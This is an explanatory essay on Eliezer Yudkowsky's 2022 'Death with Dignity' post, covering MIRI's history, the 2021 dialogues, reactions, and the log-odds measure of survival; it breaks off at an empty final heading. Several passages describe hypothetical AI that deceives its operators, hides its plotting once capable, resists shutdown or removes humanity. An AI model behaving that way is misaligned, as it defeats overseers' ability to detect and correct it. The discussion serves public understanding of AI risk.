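# MIRI's "Death with Dignity" Post of April 2022 and Its Reception

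## MIRI, LessWrong and the pessimism on record before April 2022

"MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, posted on the internet forum LessWrong on 1 April 2022. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded and that studies the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to make such AI safe, and urged readers to keep improving the odds anyway. Readers disagreed about whether he meant it and how the essay affected those who took it at face value. Much of its pessimism was already public. MIRI's leaders had expressed low hopes on and off since 2014, and Yudkowsky had used the phrase about dying with dignity in print five months earlier.

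### AGI, alignment and p(doom)

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, unlike a chess program, which does only one thing. Alignment is the problem of making a powerful AI reliably pursue what its makers intend. This is hard partly because developers do not write a modern AI's behavior line by line. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and they cannot tell what the system is aiming at by reading those numbers. People in the field half-jokingly use "p(doom)" for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These estimates depend a good deal on what the speaker counts as doom and over what period.

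People who fear that a misaligned AGI would kill everyone do not assume that it would hate anyone. A system that plans by modeling the consequences of its actions will find it useful, for almost any goal, to gather resources, stay switched on and mislead whoever might interfere. Researchers call these convergent instrumental strategies. People could obstruct such a system by turning it off or by building a second AGI to compete with it. Yudkowsky has given the possibility of a rival AGI as a reason to expect a superintelligence to remove people.

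Yudkowsky argued in a September 2021 group chat, which MIRI published that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, that training bad behavior out of a weak AI would probably not hold once the AI became far more capable. He gave the analogy of a young AGI trained to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts. If developers then made it far more capable without retraining it, the general machinery behind its arithmetic would probably carry over better than the trained exception, and it would work out that the answer is 4. He expected the same of an AI trained not to manipulate people while it was still too weak to fool anyone. When it became more capable, its planning machinery would find manipulation again, in forms its overseers could not recognize. They could not correct the error by further training because it would have killed them.

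One of the chat's anonymous participants disagreed, arguing that an AI useful enough to solve complex problems for people would need deep corrections from the start, and that faults of this kind would show up in weaker systems, where attentive designers would catch them. Yudkowsky replied that hiding what it is doing is also a useful strategy for a sufficiently capable system. They disagreed about how far good behavior in weak systems is evidence about strong ones. If Yudkowsky is right that it is poor evidence, his own forecast is also hard to check before strong systems exist.

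Yudkowsky was also pessimistic because he thought there would be little time to align an AGI. He expected that once one group had built one, others would have their own within three months to two years, by theft or by their own work. To survive, the first group would have to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal one. This would require a very capable system, aligned quickly and correctly on the first serious attempt.

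### The institute and the forum

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original purpose was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was entirely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to what he then called the "Friendly AI" problem, now called alignment. From roughly 2006 to 2012 it put most of its effort into building a community of people who cared about reasoning well and about threats to humanity's survival. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it cut back on outreach in 2013 and concentrated on mathematical research. Luke Muehlhauser was its executive director at the time.

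Nate Soares succeeded Muehlhauser in June 2015. In *Introductions*, a post on MIRI's blog, Soares (2015) recalled that he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while working at Google, and took a job at the institute soon afterwards. In about a year he wrote a dozen papers, half as main author. He and Yudkowsky set the tone of MIRI's public statements for the rest of the period.

LessWrong grew out of the same effort to build a community. Yudkowsky started it in 2009, and his series of essays on rationality, known as the Sequences, became its founding texts. Anyone can open an account. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, affects how prominently the site displays them. Votes from members who have earned more karma count for more. Comments are threaded, so a single remark can start a long debate, often with the author taking part.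 A high score means that established members thought a post worth other people's attention, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed with it.

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and was one of the first people to work on alignment, and many of the field's researchers had come to the subject through his writing. In the September 2021 chat, the first question for him was how he would reassign the researchers present if he were dictator over their work, and another participant asked him for more direction on where to put their efforts. When someone with that standing says he sees no way out, readers may take it as information about the problem as well as about his mood.

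### From 5 per cent to "largely failed"

The earliest recorded figure from someone who later led MIRI dates from 2014. In a story about MIRI and others, Richard Waters of the *Financial Times* reported that Soares, not yet director, saw only a 5 per cent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. MIRI (2014) recommended the story on its blog as a good piece. The wording is the newspaper's paraphrase, and a chance of building adequate safeguards is not quite the same as a chance of survival, but the figure is in keeping with the pessimism of 2022.

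Soares then became more hopeful. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. MIRI prepared a technical research agenda for it, to which Soares contributed six papers. The research priorities that accompanied the conference's open letter drew heavily on that agenda. Soares was impressed by the spirit of cooperation and by how well some of the important people seemed to understand the problem, and for a time he put humanity's chance of success in double digits. He later lowered it twice, once because the political situation had worsened and once because he decided that those people understood less than he had thought.

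Meanwhile, MIRI had committed its research to a new program. In 2017 it began looking for a technical basis for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks through repeated small adjustments. MIRI hoped to find components of thought transparent enough for people to see what a system built from them was doing. It kept most of this work private. In December 2019 it reported steady progress but admitted that it was disappointed with the concrete results.

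A year later MIRI gave up on the program as its main line of research. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Part of the reasoning was that alignment research has to succeed before AGI arrives, so an approach that advances too slowly is worth abandoning even if it might eventually work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old lines of research, and others moved to new experiments. Because so much of the work was secret, outsiders had no good way to judge how close it had come to succeeding.

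MIRI does not seem to have been short of money. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, had received $4.38 million that year from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and held no formal winter fundraiser because it preferred to wait until its plans were firmer. It also kept publishing theoretical work, such as Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a mathematical account of what it is to be an agent in an environment.

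MIRI's leaders wrote in the update that they remained "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals they had seen from anyone. Losing faith in their own had not made the alternatives look better, and they said they were regrouping. So fifteen months before the April essay, the institute had publicly told its supporters that its main plan had not worked and that it knew of no good replacement.

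### The dialogues of late 2021

In 2021, MIRI tried to find out why other researchers were less pessimistic. Between September and November it hosted a series of written conversations, most of them in chatrooms, and it began publishing the logs in November. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists the participants, who included Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind, Richard Ngo (by then at OpenAI), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center.

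Ngo doubted that intelligence and dangerous goals had to arrive together. He thought people might build systems that understood the world much better than humans do but were much less inclined to act on it, and use them to help solve alignment before anyone built more dangerous ones. He cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence, because it could do a fair amount of reasoning without behaving much like an agent. Yudkowsky thought hard scientific reasoning and the pursuit of outcomes in the world had too much in common to separate. He compared them to driving red cars and driving blue cars, saying that a system trained to do the first is very nearly able to do the second, whether its makers want that or not.

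Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about the pace of AI progress. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought the essential technology for AGI already existed in systems like GPT-3, and that steadily adding computing power would increase its effects gradually and predictably over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that the discovery would probably come as a surprise and lead very quickly to systems able to save or destroy the world. Gradual progress would give people time to see failures and repair them, but Yudkowsky's scenario leaves little time for that.

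Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who joined the September chat under his own name, agreed with most of Yudkowsky's specific points but was much more hopeful, because he expected mathematical proof to keep AI within safe limits. Yudkowsky replied that he did not see what the theorem would be. One can prove facts about the arithmetic inside a neural network, he said, but those facts do not show whether the system is trying to harm people.

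Opinion inside MIRI also varied. A staff member's 2021 survey got answers from only five MIRI researchers, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. Five answers are too few to represent the institute, but at least one of Yudkowsky's colleagues thought the chance of survival was about one in three.

MIRI left the transcripts almost unedited to show the disagreements as they had happened, which made them long. Many people who heard that Yudkowsky had become very pessimistic had not read the thousands of words in which he gave his reasons, and some complained in the following months that they could not tell what had changed his mind.

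### "Dignity" before the essay

Yudkowsky's answer to that first question in the September chat, about reassigning researchers, contains the phrase that later became famous. He began with "I don't know." The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for a miracle and prepare for it, and that preparing would probably look like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". He used "mainline" to mean the course of events he thought most likely, in which everyone dies.

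Yudkowsky used "miracle" to mean what MIRI called a "positive model violation", a helpful development that contradicted his picture of the world. He did not mean divine help or an event of negligible probability. Alignment might, for example, prove easier than he believed in some respect he had not foreseen. He could not say which surprise was coming, and no single candidate seemed likely enough to plan around, so the sensible preparations were those that would be useful under many different surprises. His main example was a team of trusted researchers able to run large machine-learning experiments without publishing the results. Taking advantage of a miracle would probably require such a team, and he did not think one existed. Dignity and survival were therefore connected from the start, because the competence that would make failure less shameful would also help people use a miracle if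 one occurred.

He used the word more sardonically that same month, in written exchanges with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that plots openly against its operators until it becomes capable enough to see that it should hide this. When the plots disappear from view, the operators congratulate themselves on their latest safety training. It would be less dignified, he wrote, to have attempted no safety training and to assume that the AI had simply grown nice, and more dignified to have built tools for reading the AI's thoughts and to fail only at some later stage. Here dignity means how competently people behave on the way to the disaster, even though the outcome is nearly the same in each case.

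Yudkowsky offered only a few ideas when asked in the September chat what dying with more dignity would look like in practice. Security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that running stolen AGI code was as bad as launching nuclear missiles. Companies might publish less, or coordinate to avoid a race. He thought none of this would save anyone without technical progress, and he was not sure what technical work to try himself. He was also wary of stirring up public fear because he thought nobody could steer it. MIRI moved away from that judgment in 2023, when it turned to policy and public communication. Yudkowsky called his view of the field that was supposed to make the technical progress "very grim", and most of its output fake, pointless or predictable. His few exceptions included Christiano, whose ideas he considered wrong but at least fundamental, and Chris Olah, who studies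 the inner workings of neural networks and who he thought would achieve too little too late.

In a preface to the published transcript, Yudkowsky had already passed on a warning from the researcher Andrew Critch that gloom about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible will not attempt it. Yudkowsky accepted the point and added that he thought some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He wrote that even a year's delay was worth having, because "Maybe the horse will sing." The line alludes to an old story about a condemned man who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing, reasoning that a lot can happen in a year.

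The last of the dialogues, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), appeared on MIRI's site on 2 March 2022. It discusses why an AI's good behavior might carry over to new situations less readily than its abilities do. The same day, researchers from several organizations took readers' questions on LessWrong in a session announced as *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022). MIRI published no replacement for the strategy it had given up in December 2020 until Yudkowsky announced one on April Fools' Day, 1 April 2022.

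## What the post argues

Yudkowsky opened the post with a forecast, proposed an attitude to go with it, and then answered questions from an imaginary reader who keeps arguing. The forecast is the part most people remember, but most of the text is about how someone who accepts it should reason and behave. At least one prominent researcher who rejected Yudkowsky's odds agreed with much of that advice.

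### The opening forecast

Yudkowsky began with his own institute, writing that MIRI had failed to solve alignment and at least knew that it had failed. He then turned to two of the few researchers whose work he had praised the previous autumn. One of them, Paul Christiano, had spent years on ways for people to use AI systems to help them supervise more capable ones. Yudkowsky wrote that these schemes were incredibly complicated and had no chance of working before DeepMind destroyed the world. He gave no argument for this in the post, so readers had to look for one in the dialogues of late 2021.

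The post discusses Chris Olah's attempts to understand the inner workings of neural networks at greater length. Yudkowsky imagines the best they could achieve at their current rate of progress. In his scenario, somebody at DeepMind warns, very tentatively, that a system twenty days into its training might be planning to start deceiving its operators. The managers ask what they should do, but nobody can tell them, because a tool that detects a plan to kill people doesn't show how to build an AI without such a plan. The managers carry on, reasoning that the AI may not really mean it, that rival projects are close behind, and that nobody can do anything anyway if the gloomy prophecies are true. The warning signal soon disappears, but the danger presumably remains.

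In their last excuse, the managers treat the bad case as hopeless and so plan only for the good one, which is the same mistake Yudkowsky attacks later in the post. The excuse also shows how pessimism could do harm if it spread to the people in charge, which is close to what Andrew Critch warned Yudkowsky about in 2021.

In this scene, the managers can detect a fault but cannot repair it. Their only option is to stop, and they expect that their rivals would not. Better tools would partly change this. If Olah's methods could show plainly that a system was planning to deceive, the managers could no longer plead uncertainty, and other companies could check their own systems for the same thing. Later in the post, Yudkowsky considered something like this and thought it would not help enough. He wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory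 would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Yudkowsky added that getting people to listen was not the main problem. Yet in this example two companies listen, and everybody dies because a third is free to go ahead. A rule that bound all three would at least allow more time. His pessimism here is mostly technical, since extra time saves nobody unless someone uses it to solve alignment.

Yudkowsky clarified in the comments where he thought the difficulty lay. A reader had brought up *Groundhog Day*, a film whose hero relives a single day until he gets it right. Yudkowsky replied that with unlimited restarts he could obviously solve alignment, and so could Soares or Christiano. Perhaps even Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known skeptic about these dangers, could do it once five or so failures had broken his optimism. With only one restart, Yudkowsky still did not see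 how to win. He thought alignment was possible in principle, but that people would have to manage it without the chance to learn from fatal failures.

### Failing well as preparation

His next worry was motivation. When the chance of survival is close enough to zero, people still round it to zero after it doubles, so they struggle to find the motivation to work on doubling it. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short restatement of the post, says that people who care a great deal about survival and see no decent chance of it will often do nothing, even though one of their options is still better than the others. Ideally, they would change their psychology, but the record suggests that this is very hard.

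Yudkowsky proposed that people change their goal to helping humanity die with slightly more dignity than it otherwise would. As in his exchanges with Tallinn, he ranked the ways humanity could fail. In the worst, it dies without anyone having noticed the danger. It is a little better if people try to build a warning system but run out of time because the newest AI stores its numbers in a slightly different format. It is better still if the warning reaches the managers and they find reasonable grounds for going ahead anyway. On this view, Olah's research is worth doing because without it humanity would probably fail in one of the worse ways.

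Yudkowsky defended MIRI's record by arguing that nobody could know alignment would be too hard before anyone had tried. One serious effort might have solved it, and somebody had to find out. He wrote that a more dignified planet would have identified the real difficulties and put thousands of its brightest young people to work on them, instead of letting them go into theoretical physics as Earth does.

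Yudkowsky then gave dignity a practical purpose, beyond the consolation it seems to offer up to this point. He called this the real subtext, and it repeated a point from the September 2021 chat: the effort that makes a failure dignified also prepares people to use a miracle, if his picture of AGI turns out to be wrong in a helpful way.

He immediately took most of this back. He argued that when an engineer is fundamentally wrong about rocketry, the rocket usually explodes sooner and in an unforeseen way, rather than needing half the fuel. He also didn't expect frightened people to suddenly become careful and reasonable. He therefore advised readers to act in ways that would help if a miracle came, but not to let their feelings depend on one. He defined dignity points in terms of the log odds of survival, and said that anyone who gains humanity one point personally dies with a hundred.

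The imaginary reader's first question (Q1) is whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. "Don't be ridiculous," Yudkowsky answered. He argued that giving up would not make survival more likely, and he thought it beneath his dignity to pretend that he did not regret the death of his planet. He had worked hardest when he put the chance of survival at around 50 per cent, because effort changes the probability most in that range, and had knowingly burned himself out to some degree. Now he was taking some time partly off and trying a little less hard. He wrote that people who fight a little longer die with a little more dignity, as long as they do not delude themselves about the probable outcome.

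Yudkowsky's message is mixed, because he tells readers to keep fighting but gives the example of a man easing off. The two are consistent if a person has limited effort and should use it when it matters most. But that reasoning depends on the ordinary probability of survival, which Yudkowsky had just advised his readers to stop using as their measure.

The slogan made the confusion worse. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply posted within days, Jeffrey Ladish pointed out that "dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but objected to the name. A commenter on the essay defended the name on practical grounds, arguing that someone who sees no chance of survival under either of two plans may still be able to tell that one is saner and more careful. The commenter compared this to tidying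 a program's code without knowing where the bugs are. This seems to me the most useful thing about the word "dignity", if people are better at judging dignity than tiny changes in the risk of extinction.

### Betting on a favorite scheme

In Q2, the questioner has a clever plan for saving the world that other people think is almost certainly doomed. The questioner asks why they shouldn't act as though these critics are wrong, since everyone will die anyway if the critics are right.

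The argument has a respectable form. To choose between actions, a planner multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Futures that end the same way whatever the planner does add the same amount to each total, so they cannot affect the choice and the planner can ignore them. If humanity survives only in the futures where the plan works, the planner should think only about those.

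Yudkowsky denied that humanity could survive only if a particular hoped-for plan worked. He thought that in the surviving worlds, people had mostly kept facing an awful reality and so were ready for a miracle that nobody had named in advance. Some miracle is much likelier than the particular one a planner hopes for. People who think as if they already live in the world where their plan works will overlook other opportunities, and they may use up resources those opportunities would have required.

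He also thought that people who reason this way rarely stop at one assumption. A researcher might make five convenient ones: AGI is thirty years away, the leading companies will agree not to race, good behavior in weak systems will carry over to strong ones, tools like Olah's will expose any deception, and managers will act on what the tools show. If each has a 20 per cent chance of being true given that the ones before it are true, the researcher ends up planning for a situation with a 0.032 per cent chance of being real, or one in 3,125. Each step feels like a one-in-five gamble at worst, and the researcher excuses each by saying that if the assumption is false, we are dead anyway. Yudkowsky wrote that if expected utility ever justified such a gamble, a person would get to make exactly one, ever.

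The assumptions might also be correlated. If AGI really is thirty years off, researchers have longer to improve their tools and companies may be in less of a hurry. If each of the other four assumptions has an 80 per cent chance once the first holds, the chance that all five hold is about 8 per cent, some 250 times as high as if they were independent. A long list of assumptions therefore doesn't discredit a plan by itself. It becomes dangerous when the planner stops tracking their combined probability, and Yudkowsky thought that most people who reason like this never track it at all.

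Yudkowsky's other objection was that first impressions of an alignment plan are a poor guide to whether it will work. He compared alignment to rocketry and computer security, where things go wrong in ways that designers did not imagine, and added that nobody could fully test an AGI before facing it. He wrote that a plan has no real chance if its inventor thinks it has a 40 per cent chance, and that even a plan that looked certain to work to Yudkowsky himself might have only about a 50 per cent chance.

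A plan with a 40 per cent chance of success drops to about a quarter of 1 per cent if it must also get past ten unforeseen obstacles, with a 60 per cent chance at each. But Yudkowsky did not say how many obstacles he expected, or how he would estimate the number. His rule also gives his own first impressions far more weight than other people's. Anyone who applies it will find it hard to learn from somebody else's good idea, because they will discount it almost entirely before discussing it.

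The post's account of the surviving worlds has a similar weakness. Nobody has watched a civilization survive AGI, so the account cannot be based on experience. It follows fairly directly from three assumptions: that no known plan has a real chance, that unforeseen openings are more likely than foreseen ones, and that the same general preparations would help with many of the unforeseen ones. The first assumption repeats the opening forecast. Someone who thinks that an existing plan has a 10 per cent chance has no reason to expect survival to depend on a surprise.

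Even among pessimists, the answer depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose a scheme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving the world, and there is a 2 per cent chance of an unforeseen opening. A well-prepared community could use that opening 20 per cent of the time, but one that had spent its resources on the scheme could use it only 10 per cent of the time. General preparation then adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival and the scheme adds 0.1, so Yudkowsky's advice is right. If the chance of an opening is only 0.5 per cent, preparation adds 0.05 points and the scheme is the better bet.

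Ladish offered a different picture of how people might win, taken from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind works out which cards could still turn the game around (the "outs") and plays as if one of them will come, while acknowledging that defeat is likely. In the question-and-answer part of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish separated comfortable improbabilities from things that have to go right if anyone is to survive. Ladish argued that any workable plan will probably need several of these things to go right, and that it is legitimate to work on one even if the others are unlikely to come together in time.

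That correction to Q2 is fair, since a researcher can spend years on a long shot without believing in it. The objection in the comments was that a Magic player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs. People who play to the outs they can think of may wreck others they never noticed. One possible out is that things are less bad than they look, in which case ordinary careful work is better than any desperate plan. Ladish had allowed for some of this by saying that people without a real out should spend their time looking for one, which in practice is close to Yudkowsky's advice.

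Yudkowsky's description of the planner in Q2 as escaping from unpleasant thoughts fits people who adopt a belief because the alternative is unbearable, but it does not fit everyone who was more hopeful than he was. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy wrote in the comments that theorists had made considerable progress in understanding deep learning and would, more likely than not, have a pretty good theory of it within a decade. Kosoy also thought that current systems lacked some of what AGI would need, so there might be more time, and had a definite path in mind toward a theory of rational agents. These claims could be wrong, but other people can check them, and none has the form "if not, we are dead anyway". A reasonable test for telling the two kinds of hope apart is whether a person would still bet on the assumption if nothing else depended on it.

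### The ethics of desperation

In Q4, an imaginary reader wants to lie for a good cause. Yudkowsky broadens his answer into a general argument against wrongdoing by desperate people, who may conclude that anything is permitted if the world is ending.

Yudkowsky started with the idea of robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people immediately think of the chance of getting caught, the cost of insurance, the damage to trust and what would happen if everyone did it, so they conclude that the robbery would have bad consequences. Others count only the help to the poor. They may sense that the robbery is wrong, but they take that feeling as an objection to judging acts by their results. He advised this second group to give up calculating and trust their ordinary sense of good and bad behavior, because otherwise they would end up like film villains whose grand schemes the audience can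 see will fail. One commenter did not find the bank example obvious and asked him to spell out the reasoning.

The post argues that the hopelessness of the situation with AI does not excuse extreme and unethical acts. Such an act could be worth considering only if it would really save the world, and Yudkowsky says none would, given how these things go in real life. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote, because a person who committed such an act would give up their ethics and get nothing in return.

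Yudkowsky says in Q5 that this made him a relatively safe person to be near at the end of the world, compared with others who knew what was coming and thought it their job to do something about it. Somebody unaware of the danger would be safer still. When the imaginary reader says that some of his self-described fans seem less safe, he answers that he failed to teach them whatever he knows, and that in hindsight he would have warned them not to try.

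Yudkowsky did not rule out wrongdoing that really would save the world, and he warned readers not to take the passage as a promise to play nice. His argument against wrongdoing rests entirely on the claim that no such act exists, so it would do little to restrain someone who accepts his forecast but believes a violent plan would work.

One reader objected that the post assumes no unethical strategy would work, but that people ought to adopt one if it improved the odds by even one in 100,000. Taken at face value, a one in 100,000 chance of saving eight billion people is worth 80,000 lives on average. The answer in the thread was that people cannot estimate such small effects and often mistake a harmful effect for a helpful one, or the reverse. If a planner's estimate could be off by one in 1,000 in either direction, an apparent gain of one in 100,000 gives almost no information about whether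 the plan helps or hurts. This argument is stronger than the one about the downsides of unethical strategies, and it works even for people who think some hope remains, because they have more to lose from a plan that backfires.

Yudkowsky himself made a similar argument to a commenter who asked about "Hail Mary" strategies, long shots that people had earlier rejected as too risky. The commenter wrote that a cornered rat should always fight. Yudkowsky asked whether the plans had significant downsides if they failed. He was more cheerful about long shots whose failure would not destroy the futures that still had hope.

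The commenter admitted that most of them did, and suggested using widespread propaganda to get people to coordinate. AI companies would form a cartel, chip supply chains would halt indefinitely, and society would shun and punish people who made AI more capable. Yudkowsky asked twice whether this would succeed and whether the world would survive if it did. The commenter replied that it would gain time, conceded that the odds were low, and moved on to another idea, in which one researcher controls an electrode wired to another's pleasure centers while both have free access to methamphetamine and LSD.

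Yudkowsky restated the plan as doing the bad thing and then almost certainly dying anyway, even if it worked. He told the commenter to step back and not injure the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for the first signs of a miracle. Yudkowsky was friendlier when the commenter then asked about enhancing human intelligence. He did not think there would be time, but he favored getting started because it seemed "a bit more dignified".

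Yudkowsky did not say which of the proposals he considered the bad thing. He did not consider slowing AI down wrong in itself, since in 2023 he publicly called for an international halt enforced by governments. That halt differs from the commenter's plan mainly in who would act and how openly.

Readers of Ladish's essay worried about the same kind of person. One argued that it is much easier to think up a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a slogan could inspire many good plans and a few reckless ones and still do harm overall. Someone replied that people drawn to rash plans tend to carry them out badly, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. This is not very reassuring, because the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

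### Advice to people who asked what to do

Yudkowsky offered little to readers who wanted instructions. When someone asked for advice on entering the field at what he must consider a very late stage, he said that he had none at the moment and that it was not clear to him what would make a difference. He did suggest that commenters who hoped to regulate AI first win a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He thought this was a much easier problem, and that they would gain valuable experience if they succeeded and lose their optimism sooner if they failed. The suggestion applied the advice in Q2 to test a hopeful belief where results will come quickly.

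Rob Bensinger, a colleague of his at MIRI, made more specific recommendations. He favored work that helps people think more clearly, both among those worried about AI and more widely in machine learning and academic science, and work that resolves the major disagreements between researchers. He also wanted more people to try to solve alignment, especially by new approaches, even if they started out pessimistic. He thought the biggest obstacle was that current AI models are opaque, which people could address by learning to understand them or by finding techniques that produce more understandable ones.

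Some of Bensinger's advice was about preparing for miracles. People could list the more plausible ones, work out what early evidence for each would look like, and decide in advance how to respond. They could also build capable teams beforehand, as Yudkowsky had wanted to do in 2021. Bensinger's example was Redwood Research, an alignment organization that might become world-class at running machine-learning experiments. People who did not want to do research could recruit others, such as physicists, who might see the problem differently. Bensinger still expected the important surprises, if any, to come from alignment research, though he thought Yudkowsky might disagree.

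Readers could easily take the wrong lesson from the post. A computer science student at MIT, asking for guidance, wrote that it had persuaded two of a group of three friends not to work on AI. They reasoned that if Yudkowsky was right, trying was hopeless, so their only hope was that he was wrong and the problem was easy or somewhat ridiculous. Christiano, whose own schemes Yudkowsky had dismissed in the opening lines, answered that this was an extreme case of the behavior the post criticizes. He wrote that many people in the field thought Yudkowsky was wildly overconfident but still believed the problem was real. Christiano basically agreed, though, that people who find the arguments for doom convincing should work to improve the odds and prepare for miracles that might actually occur, without retreating into fantasy.

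Bensinger endorsed this reply and added that a low probability of success is not negligible. He told the student to form their own understanding of the risk, especially if their concern had come from trusting other people's judgment. If alignment then looked both difficult and necessary, he said, the student should work on it as long as they expected it to do more good than the alternatives, however low the odds of success.

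## The proposed goal: log odds of survival

Yudkowsky defined a dignity point as a gain in humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability that humanity survives, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds, measured in bits, are

log₂(p/(1 − p)).

A 1 per cent chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99, or about −6.6 bits. An even chance means odds of 1 to 1, or zero bits. Each extra bit doubles the odds, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point.

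| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds (bits) | Chance after one more bit | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −9.96 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.63 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.17 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.17 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 6.63 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Plotting probability against log odds gives the S-shaped "logistic success curve" that Yudkowsky mentions. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 50 per cent, where a small gain in log odds adds about 250 times as much probability as it does at 0.1 per cent.

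Yudkowsky joked that a project could double humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%" and so earn one bit of dignity. This works only if the chance is small but not zero, so that 0.001 per cent becomes 0.002 per cent and both round to zero. Doubling a chance of exactly zero would change nothing, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Readers wanted to know how small Yudkowsky thought the chance of survival was. Raemon, a LessWrong user, could not tell how many zeros he had in mind. The post's one clue is that it treats a scheme with a 0.1 per cent chance of working as an improvement. Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as low as one in a billion. One in 100,000 was well below Bensinger's own estimate, but it did not make him think that they had misunderstood each other.

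Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent takes about 10 bits, and raising it from one in 100,000 takes nearly 17. Yudkowsky agreed that humanity would survive with enough bits, but he expected a handful of projects to contribute a few, followed by more bad news.

### Agreeing on progress while disagreeing about doom

Christiano disagreed with most of the post's empirical claims and disliked most of its words, but he liked the idea of valuing actions by log odds. He thought it suited pessimists who want to prepare for good surprises. He also thought that people with very different views of alignment could agree more easily on whether something reduces doom by one bit than on whether it halves doom.

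When Raemon asked for an example, Christiano supposed that he put the risk of doom at 20 per cent and Yudkowsky put it at 99. He then imagined that researchers found a practical way to make sense of the alien knowledge inside an AI model, and that their solution suggested how to approach other hard problems. Christiano might lower his estimate to 10 per cent and Yudkowsky might lower his to 98. These changes are nearly equal in log odds, although the first halves the risk and the second reduces it by only about a hundredth. Christiano's odds of survival would rise from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1, a gain of 1.17 bits, and Yudkowsky's from 1 to 99 to 2 to 98, a gain of 1.01 bits. Christiano thought their real disagreement was about how doomed humanity was to begin with.

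Another commenter compared alignment to opening a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 provides log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials needs another 6.6 bits, and someone who thinks it has ten needs another 29.9, but they agree on how much they have just gained. Another comment described survivors of a plane crash who know that the shore lies to the west but not how far. An optimist who expects to swim a few miles and a pessimist who expects to swim a thousand can still agree on how far they have come and that they should keep swimming west.

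In both stories everyone agrees on what counts as progress, but alignment researchers often disagree about it. The commenter who used the lock analogy suggested training AI on human feedback as a step that both camps might welcome, because it saves people from having to spell out what they want. But someone who thinks such training mostly teaches an AI to look well behaved may not count it as progress. And a swimmer who really is a thousand miles from shore might do better to float and save strength in case a ship passes, which is closer to what Yudkowsky recommended.

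Thomas Kwa, another commenter, described a case in which optimists and pessimists would agree exactly on how much a piece of research helps. Suppose that alignment succeeds if the quality of the research effort exceeds some threshold T, and that quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean m and spread s. The probability of success is then 1/(1 + e^((T − m)/s)), and the natural logarithm of the odds is (m − T)/s. Research that raises the mean by d adds d/s to the log odds whatever T is, so people who disagree only about T will give the research the same score.

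This depends on the shape of the curve. If quality followed a normal distribution instead, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations would add about 0.8 bits for someone who starts at an 80 per cent chance of survival, 1.1 bits for someone at 1 per cent, and 2.1 bits for someone at one in a million. These gains differ by less than a factor of three, whereas in percentage points the gain at 80 per cent is more than 20,000 times the gain at one in a million. So Christiano's point holds up reasonably well even when Kwa's assumption fails, provided people agree that the research helps.

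### The trouble with averaging log odds

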